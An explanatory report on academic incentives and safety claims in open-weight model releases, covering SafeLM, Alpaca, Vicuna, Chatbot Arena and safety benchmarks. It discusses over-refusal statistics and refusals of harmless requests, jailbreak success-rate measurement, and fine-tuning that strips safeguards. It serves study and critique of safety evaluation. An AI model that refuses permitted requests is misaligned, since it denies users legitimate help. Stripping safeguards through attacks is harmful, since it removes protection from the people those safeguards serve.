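# How Academic Incentives Shape Safety Claims in Open Model Releases

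## What counts as a safety claim, and what academic groups gain by making one

Since 2023, university groups have released language models, the programs behind chatbots, for anyone to download, and they often describe these models as safe, aligned, robust, responsible or compliant. Any such statement by a model's makers is a safety claim, wherever it appears. Researchers who later test the models do not always confirm these claims. One possible explanation is academic incentives. A lab has to publish, attract citations and money, and find jobs for its students, and a striking safety result may help. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because there is little direct evidence about motives.

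One example is SafeLM, a model from a group based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced it, reports in its abstract that the method cut "attack success rates from 38.8% to 8.4%". On the project website, Maini and colleagues call the model "natively safe before any RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to shape a model's behaviour after its main training). The download page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, repeats "natively safe" but gives no safety scores or list of limitations. Press releases also use such language. The *Apertus* announcement from the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, presents the model as a blueprint for "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI".

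### The basic terms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model decline harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. When a model declines to answer, the response is called a refusal.

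Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training, on purpose or by accident. A safeguard that survives such changes is called tamper-resistant. University groups mostly work with small models, which here means roughly 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. SafeLM has 1.7 billion.

Groups usually post their models on a model hub, a public download site. Hugging Face is by far the most important hub. Each model there has a model card, a documentation page written by its makers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores or users' votes. The questions in a safety benchmark are typically harmful requests, and a second language model, called the grader model, often classifies each answer as harmful or not.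 Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with when someone deliberately tries to make it comply.

### Four strengths of claim

"Safe" can mean several things, and evidence that a model is safe in one sense may be irrelevant to another. It helps to sort safety claims by how much they assert.

| Claim | What the makers assert | What would test it |
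|---|---|---|
| Design | They trained the model with safety in mind | Inspecting the data and code; retraining without the safety steps and comparing |
| Benchmark | The model scores well on a safety benchmark | Rerunning the same questions with the same grader and number of tries, plus a set of harmless requests |
| Resistance | The model withstands deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards | Adaptive evaluation, in which testers know the defence and adjust the test to it; for open weights, attempts to modify the model as well |
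| Deployment | The model is fit for a stated use | Trials with the intended users and tasks, a check against the relevant law, and a record of incidents after release |

In a follow-up audit, someone, usually an outsider, tests the claimed properties after publication. The audit can address any of the four, but it cannot turn a weak claim into a strong one.

The SafeLM paper shows that a design claim can be true of a less safe model. Maini and colleagues trained one version only on the web text that their filter had scored as safest, and its attack success rate rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none. A group that stopped there could have accurately written that it had removed harmful content from the training data.

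The same paper shows that a good benchmark score may be weak evidence of safety. After ordinary safety training, all of the group's models scored close to zero on four standard benchmarks, including the conventional model, which was trained on unfiltered web text. Maini and colleagues call this apparent alignment "misleading". When they then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, the conventional model's rate nearly quadrupled. The 38.8% in the abstract was measured after this mathematics training, but someone who read only the abstract would probably take it for the rate of a conventional model as released.

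From that starting point, the group added ingredients one at a time. The rate was 33.6% after rewriting harmful text in an educational style, 25.1% after adding examples of refusals, 20.0% after adding moral education material, and about 8% after tagging harmful passages during pretraining. The card does not specify which of these recipes produced the downloadable model, but the model name in its sample code lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education, and not tagging. If that name is complete, the downloadable model matches the 20.0% recipe better than the one behind the headline figure.

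A low score can also result from over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across many languages, includes harmless requests for this reason. In its results, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b combines near-zero attack success with a high rate of refusing harmless requests in every language. The SafeLM paper is not quite consistent about over-refusal. Its introduction reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its later test on harmless requests found no such effect.

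Fine-tuning on mathematics tests resistance by imitating a user who damages the safeguard by accident. This is a better test than a benchmark score alone, but a weaker one than an opponent who has read the paper and wants to undo its method. Even so, Maini and colleagues describe models as "Robust" against attacks in the heading of their main results figure. Readers who see "Natively safe" on a page without numbers could assume any of the four claims, including fitness for deployment, which the group does not assert.

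### Why the number of tries matters

The simplest attack success rate is successes divided by attempts, so a model that complies in 8 of 100 attempts has a rate of 8%. Most studies count requests instead of attempts, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testers may try each request many times and record a success if any try works. Two studies can therefore report an "attack success rate" and mean different quantities.

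The difference is large. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single try succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Even a 1% chance per try gives about 60% over 90 tries. The same model can therefore have a low or high success rate depending on how many tries are allowed.

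The assumption of independence can fail badly, though. If a model always complies with one request in ten and never with the other nine, its average rate per try is again 10%, but the overall rate after twenty tries is also 10%, because repeating a request always gives the same result. The overall rate depends on how the probability of success is spread across requests, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in an experiment with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The average rate for a single try stayed near 20% across almost all the text-generation settings they used, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries varied a great deal, because some settings gave many more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none.

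Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. On the first try, every answer contained a refusal phrase. They then collected 100 answers to each unchanged request. The model now failed on all 50 requests according to a crude check for refusal phrases, and on 25 according to a grader model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. If the grader is right, a group that tries each request only once can truthfully report zero failures for a model that would fail on about half the requests if a user kept trying.

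Graders are the other source of error. In the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase check and 2.7% according to the grader model. Many of the answers contained no refusal phrase but didn't answer the request either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a grader's errors can also make one model look safer than another when both comply equally often. For example, two models might each truly comply half the time, and a grader might judge about 80% of the answers from either correctly. If its errors lean towards false alarms for one model and missed failures for the other, the measured rates can come out at 60% and 46%. Rates from two studies are worth comparing only when both used the same requests, the same number of tries, and a grader whose errors someone has checked on each model.

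### What a release can bring, and what a university group lacks

A model release gives a university group a paper that a conference may accept, as well as citations, downloads and funding. Maini and colleagues' SafeLM paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the 38.8% and 8.4% figures still in its abstract. The SafeLM card includes a ready-made reference for others to cite. Downloads are a public sign of use. When INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University, announced the second version of its Ukrainian model, it reported directly under the headline that people had downloaded the first more than 10,000 times in a few months. Funding often comes as computing time. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* announces the multilingual model EuroLLM-22B together with a public grant of 2 million hours on the chips of a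 European supercomputer.

These examples show that releases bring attention and resources, but not that safety language does. SafeLM's instruction-tuned version, which is presented as natively safe, had 32 downloads in the month recorded on its model card, although what drives downloads on Hugging Face is a separate question.

The job market underlies all this. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers by the French research agency CNRS. Those hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22. Universities also train many more PhDs than they have permanent posts for. Machine learning graduates have well-paid alternatives in industry, which might soften the pressure to publish or might just change who judges their publication lists. Academia and industry also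 overlap. Several SafeLM authors also list a company affiliation, either DatologyAI or the AI security firm Gray Swan AI, so they could have commercial motives as well as academic ones.

University groups most obviously lack computing power. *Position* (2024), an essay in favour of publishing negative results in machine learning, notes that industry now produces most of the significant models. A group that cannot compete on size or general ability has some reason to compete on openness, language coverage or safety. This is an inference, and none of these sources measures it.

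Staff for testing may be the scarcer resource. The experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues required 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. Generating them from a small model is not very expensive, but someone still has to choose the requests, check the grader against human judgement and look for attacks missing from the benchmark. A handful of students with a conference deadline will find that hard to do well. Any serious problem they find could also be a reason not to publish their own paper.

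### How rigour can fall without deceit

Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of how competition for publications affects research methods over time. Each of the model's 100 labs has an effort level from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorously it works, and a power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect.

In every round, each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log10(effort), which falls as effort rises because careful work takes longer. A lab that starts a study picks a new hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true. If the hypothesis is true, the lab gets a positive result with probability W, the lab's power. If it is false, the lab gets a positive result with probability W / (1 + (1 − W) × effort), so more effort means fewer false positives. Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

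Putting a power of 0.8 into these formulas gives the following for three levels of effort.

| Effort | False hypotheses that test positive | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of those papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The sloppiest lab publishes more than eight times as much as the careful one, and most of the surplus is false.

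The program applies selection at the end of each round. It draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one that has earned the most from its publications starts a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes. This represents successful professors whose students go on to run their own labs. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. This happened because labs with quicker methods start more new labs, even though no lab in the model cheats or adjusts its methods in response to the rewards.

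Replicating published studies slowed the decline but did not stop it. Effort still fell to its lowest level in a set of runs where half of all studies were replications and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Careful labs could do better on average under such rules, but a few sloppy labs escaped detection by luck and became the top performers, whose methods spread.

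*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original that made labs ignore their inherited tendency to replicate. With the error fixed, replications increased for a time, until they made up nearly all studies, because low-effort replications were easy to publish, but effort still fell. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) issued a correction and kept their conclusion.

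*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) poses a more serious challenge. In its model, effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses. A careless lab's hypotheses are true 1% of the time, and a very careful lab's are true up to 25% of the time. The field can still slide to minimum effort, but it can also settle into a stable state where effort is high and false positives are rare, because careful labs find enough true results to keep up. Giving every lab better hypotheses regardless of effort did not have this effect. Much therefore depends on whether being careful helps labs in a given field find enough additional true results to make up for the extra effort. For safety research, the question would be whether careful groups more often invent safeguards that work, or mainly discover sooner that theirs do not.

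### Publishable and true

While selection works on labs over generations, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe in *Scientific Utopia* what happens within a single project, starting with one of their own. Motyl and Nosek had asked 1,979 people to match shades of grey and found that political moderates did so more accurately than people on the far left or right (p = .01, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred). The result was appealing, and Motyl was about to look for a job. Before submitting it, they ran the study again with 1,300 people, enough to almost certainly detect the original effect. The effect vanished (p = .59). Nosek and colleagues admit they regretted checking and might have ignored the second study if their lab mates had not known about it.

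They argue that publishing findings and getting them right are different goals, and that publishing brings much more tangible rewards. They think outright fraud is rare, partly because everyone recognises it as wrong, and that the more common danger is motivated reasoning. Researchers look hard for faults in a disappointing result and accept a welcome one, or they try several reasonable analyses and come to believe in the one that worked. Researchers can make these choices in good faith because many of them are defensible in some circumstances.

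Safety testing involves many such choices, including which benchmark to run, how many tries to allow, which grader to trust, and when to stop looking for attacks. For each, a group can find a respectable reason to take the option that gives the lower number, though this doesn't show that groups do so. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% of whom admitted to selective reporting, and proposes a similar survey for machine learning, where the practices may or may not be as common.

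Both accounts concern science in general, and they are hypotheses when applied to model releases. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends the selection argument to AI research and its peer review, with the added worry that automation lets researchers adapt to rewards faster. But the argument fits model releases imperfectly. Smaldino and McElreath ran each simulation for a million rounds, or about ten thousand lab lifetimes, whereas university groups have been releasing chat models for less than four years. Hardly any students have had time to found labs, so if selection is at work, it must be through groups copying one another's recipes. Open weights also make retesting far easier than it is in psychology, because outsiders can download the model that the claim describes. An inflated claim would not by itself show that incentives had caused it, because an honest group with too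 few testers would make the same mistake. Better evidence would be that errors mostly favor the group making the claim, and that groups that test their own models harder publish less or get less attention as a result.

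## Alpaca, Vicuna and Chatbot Arena: the first university chat models and a public ranking

Stanford's Alpaca and its rival Vicuna came out in March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT. They showed that a university group could build a passable chatbot for a few hundred dollars. Their developers made bold claims about quality and hardly any about safety. Both models are long obsolete, but the Vicuna group went on to build Chatbot Arena, the public ranking on which many later models competed.

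### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. They needed examples of instructions with good answers, so they showed samples from 175 human-written examples to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI rented out online, and had it produce more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

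Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues said they were "quite surprised" and acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. With 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, and the judges, though blinded, had a stake in the result.

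The Alpaca team was blunt about safety. They allowed only academic use, partly because of Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms, and partly because "we have not designed adequate safety measures". They listed false statements, toxic language and stereotypes as known problems, and showed Alpaca getting the capital of Tanzania wrong. Their public demo had a content filter and a hidden watermark in the text, but they noted that anyone who had the weights or trained a similar model could get around both. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that it had mostly served its purpose.

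Alpaca's makers explicitly declined to claim that the model was ready for deployment, but they did cite safety as a reason to release it. They argued that academics needed a model like this to study the failings of chatbots, and that these benefits outweighed the risk of showing bad actors how cheap the recipe was. Admitting the gaps probably did them little harm, since Alpaca's appeal was its quality at that price.

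### Vicuna and the 90% figure

Vicuna followed 17 days later, from students and advisers at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The group, which published as LMSYS, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. Training cost around $300. The full title of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) includes the claim "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk leads to a note about "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4".

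GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the 80 test questions, ten in each of eight categories, and judged the answers. For each question, it compared Vicuna's answer with one other model's and scored both out of 10. The group added up the scores for each pairing.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
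| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 92% in the last row is a ratio of total scores, not a share of ChatGPT's ability. By the same arithmetic, plain LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality though it had not been trained to follow instructions, so even a weak model evidently scores high on this scale. Vicuna's total also varies by 66 points depending on which model it is compared with. In the same test, GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions, a less flattering result for Vicuna. LMSYS noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, and that the method was not yet rigorous.

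Near the end of the Vicuna announcement, the group acknowledges that the model had not been "sufficiently optimized" to guarantee safety. They added a filter to the demo to address this, but anyone who downloaded the weights got a model without it. Their caveats were honest, but the claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality spread more widely.

### What imitation copied

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that claims like Vicuna's had spread through the technology world and convinced many people that open models were rapidly catching up. They were well placed to check these claims, since most of them had just released their own imitation model, Koala, and the Vicuna team had thanked three of them for advice.

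"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on varying amounts of ChatGPT output, much of it from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The imitation looked successful at first, as the workers judged around 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

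Tests with checkable answers gave a different picture. One of them, Natural Questions, asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers, 7B model | Correct answers, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA) | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Imitating ChatGPT in general therefore made the models worse at facts, while imitating it on one narrow task brought them close to ChatGPT's performance on that task. Increasing the number of general conversations did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

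The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT gave a list again on 83% of second tries. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge, or without much time, had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which casts doubt on Vicuna's evaluation, although the study did not test Vicuna.

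As the group trained on more ChatGPT output, its models became less toxic on a standard test because they had picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining questionable requests. A university group could thus acquire some visible safety behaviour from its training data without designing any. The toxicity test does not measure whether these copied refusals hold up under deliberate attack.

The study is also a counterexample to any simple story about incentives, because most of its authors were undermining a claim that benefited their own model. But researchers can also have an incentive to show that a fashionable method fails, since that can make a very good paper.

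### From votes to a rating

LMSYS had called chatbot evaluation an open problem, and its next project asked the public to judge the models. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Voting began in April 2023. By January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's own paper, more than 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on over 50 models.

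Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The site first used Elo, the rating system familiar from chess, and then moved to the closely related Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On a chess-like scale this is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

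Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model with a 100-point lead has about a 64% chance. A computer finds the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points, so A is rated about 382 points above C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even though voters have never compared the two directly. If voters do compare them and A wins only 80% of the time, no set of ratings fits every result exactly, so the computed ratings are a compromise.

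This works well if the votes for each model are a fair sample and if a single scale can order all the models. But the rating doesn't record why people voted, so a vote against a wrong answer counts the same as a vote against a refusal.

*Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that Chatbot Arena began as a Berkeley research project, was incorporated as a company in April 2025, and has sold evaluations to businesses since that September. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The company, formerly LMArena, is now called Arena and still runs its free voting site. Some of its paying customers may be developers whose models it ranks, which would be a conflict of interest, though neither article reports that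 payment has affected any model's ranking.

### How voters treat refusals

If voters dislike refusals, a ranking built on votes will favour models that refuse less. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined this using nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons in which the user made a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them that was right on 88% of held-out examples, and used it to sort the rest. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals; technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information; and disclaimers, which mention such a concern but attempt the task anyway.

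| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. The gap remained after Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of the answers. Voters were somewhat more favorable toward longer refusals and those that engaged with the request.

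Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the requests behind the ethical refusals, and it did not flag 70% of them. Many of these were things like mild jokes or cheating in video games, where a safety researcher might also call the refusal a mistake, so the refusals' losses do not by themselves show that voters punish safety. Refusals won slightly more often when the filter did flag the request (11% of the time instead of 7%). But even when the flag was for illicit activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won (34% against 15%, with the rest ties), so on these requests models were penalized for behaving as their makers presumably intended.

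If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal earns 0.285 of a win on average, compared with 0.5 for a model facing an equally strong opponent. By this rough calculation, a model that refuses 2.7% of requests, the average in Pasch's data, would lose about 4 rating points, or about 6 using Pasch's adjusted estimates. At a refusal rate of 10%, it would lose about 15 to 24 points. The penalty for each refusal is severe, but most Arena users ask for harmless things, so a moderately cautious model loses very few points. A model that refuses often could drop several places where many models have similar ratings.

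Arena votes cannot show whether users would have liked an answer better than a refusal, because requests that draw refusals differ from other requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, could better estimate the effect of refusing because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev matched such cases in logs of real conversations and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, users were about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. The Vicuna models and early versions of GPT-4 had some of the largest drops.

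Vicuna refused often enough to measure, even though its makers had said little about safety. This is consistent with the idea that imitation models pick up refusals from ChatGPT. Kireyev assumes that nothing else about the matched requests affected both the refusal and the user's reaction. A user giving up after a refusal isn't always a bad outcome, because the safeguard is meant to make users give up on truly harmful requests.

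The preference seems to extend beyond safety. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are answers the model made up. Where refusals were infrequent, explaining the reason for them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A group can therefore make a cautious model look better or worse by choosing the judge. The difference is also a reason for caution when comparing Vicuna's 90%, which came from GPT-4, with a later rank that came from people.

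### Private testing and unequal data

Votes can also mislead if some developers get more chances than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could enter several unnamed variants of a model, look at the scores and publish only one. Among private variants tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

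Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the model variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect but gave two different estimates of its size, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

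The operators answered point by point in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The operators also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

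LMArena seems to be right about the simulation, but picking the highest-scoring copy still inflates the score, even when the margins overlap. The copies' margins were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, luck alone would put the best of 27 identical copies roughly 20 points too high, at least until new votes arrived. That is far less than 100 points but still enough to pass several competitors.

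LMArena added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is reasonable if "better" means preferred by voters, but the variant voters prefer may not be the safest. By the calculation above, a variant that refuses 10% of requests would score about 11 to 18 points below an otherwise equal one that refuses 2.7%, so a developer who selects by votes would tend to drop the one that refuses more. None of these sources shows that any developer chose a variant for that reason.

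There was also a dispute over who received the data. Developers whose models appear in more comparisons see more of what users ask, and can train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of the gap comes from which models each side counted as open. Singh and colleagues reported a separate 29.7% for models that are open-weight but not fully open-source, which brings their combined share for open models to 38.6%.

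Academic and non-profit labs do poorly on either count. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data. Singh and colleagues put this at 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs, including Stanford, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, which leaves those labs with less than 1%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied, fairly, that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

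Both sides had interests to protect. Eight of the critique's thirteen authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena was defending its main product. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also promised to state the rule on variants more clearly, to mark retired models, and to label a score provisional for the first 2,000 votes after release if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address what he considered the central issue, which was that developers could discard low scores without publishing them.

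### What reviewers ask for

Rankings may influence university groups that never enter one, since peer reviewers can ask how a new method compares with the top models. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about this. All three who worked on natural language processing, the field that produces most language models, said that reviewers expected comparisons with the state of the art. One called it "a tradition that you have to compare your methods with highest SOTA". The five from other areas, including human-computer interaction and computer security, reported no such pressure. One researcher said reviewers had asked why a paper had not used larger models, which a university budget could not cover.

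This is some of the only direct testimony about these incentives, and it is limited. The researchers were students and postdocs recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. Some already knew the interviewer, who coded all the transcripts alone. Even if only half of all language-processing researchers felt this pressure, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random would all report it. Sadeghi and colleagues caution against generalising and note that interviews record what people perceive, not what happens to their papers.

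The interviews also give some reason to doubt that researchers simply chase rank. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when picking a model. All eight distrusted the rankings but would use them as a rough guide, and all preferred human votes to fixed benchmarks. When asked what the leaderboards lacked, most said prices, and the security researchers also wanted tests of how well models resist attacks.

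The three language researchers described an expectation about performance. If reviewers and rankings both reward performance, a group is more likely to be criticized for leaving out a comparison with a strong competitor than for not seriously trying to break its own safeguards. This is an inference from a handful of interviews, and reviewers of safety papers may well be stricter.

The imbalance is visible outside academia too. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, Adam Hadley wrote that the field measures capability "continuously, competitively, and openly", with leaderboards that change within hours of a release. Developers, he noted, mostly measure safety in private, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. Hadley runs a safety benchmark and so has a reason to stress the gap. Public safety benchmarks exist, whatever their scores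 measure, and university groups often report results on them. But a group usually chooses which benchmarks to run, whereas on Arena it cannot choose the questions or the voters.

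## What a safety benchmark score measures

A small group can produce a safety score for its model without writing any test questions. It picks public benchmarks, runs their prompts through the model, has a grader model judge the answers, and averages the results. The group makes choices at each step, and readers rarely learn what score other choices would have given.

### Four steps, many choices

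*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists 14 safety benchmarks and notes that there are others. Some cover a single field, such as medicine, while others cover many kinds of harm. A group can run several and report only those on which its model does well.

Next, the group runs the prompts. It chooses the number of tries, how much randomness to allow in the answers, and what standing instructions to give the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five safety filters (models that classify requests as harmful or harmless) with seven instruction templates each. One filter's accuracy varied by only a percentage point, but another's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

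A group then chooses the grader model, which is probably the most consequential choice, and the scoring rule. If it has several results, it may also average them into one number, as K2 Think does, and must decide how much each should count.

A poor scoring rule can reward a model that makes no distinctions at all. In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

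F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A model that labels everything unsafe therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

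### Measuring capability by mistake

A group can make all these choices fairly and still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. If so, developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, the practice the title refers to.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best captures how the models differ. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. For 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, the figure was 78.3%. The researchers then ranked the models by capability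 and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Four invented models show how this works.

| Model | General capability | Quiz on common misconceptions | Harmful requests refused under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35% | 70% |
| B | 55 | 48% | 80% |
| C | 70 | 60% | 60% |
| D | 85 | 74% | 65% |

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

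ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The quiz puts the models in the same order as capability does, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. For refusals, each model's two ranks differ by 2, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is −0.6. The makers of model D could truthfully announce the best truthfulness score of the four, though A and B refuse more harmful requests. And if one group made both B and D, by moving to a larger base model and leaving its safety training unchanged, its quiz score rose by 26 points without any new safety work.

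Ren and colleagues expressed the correlations as percentages and counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Some of the results for chat models are below.

| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
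| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a grader model rates highly | 78.7% |
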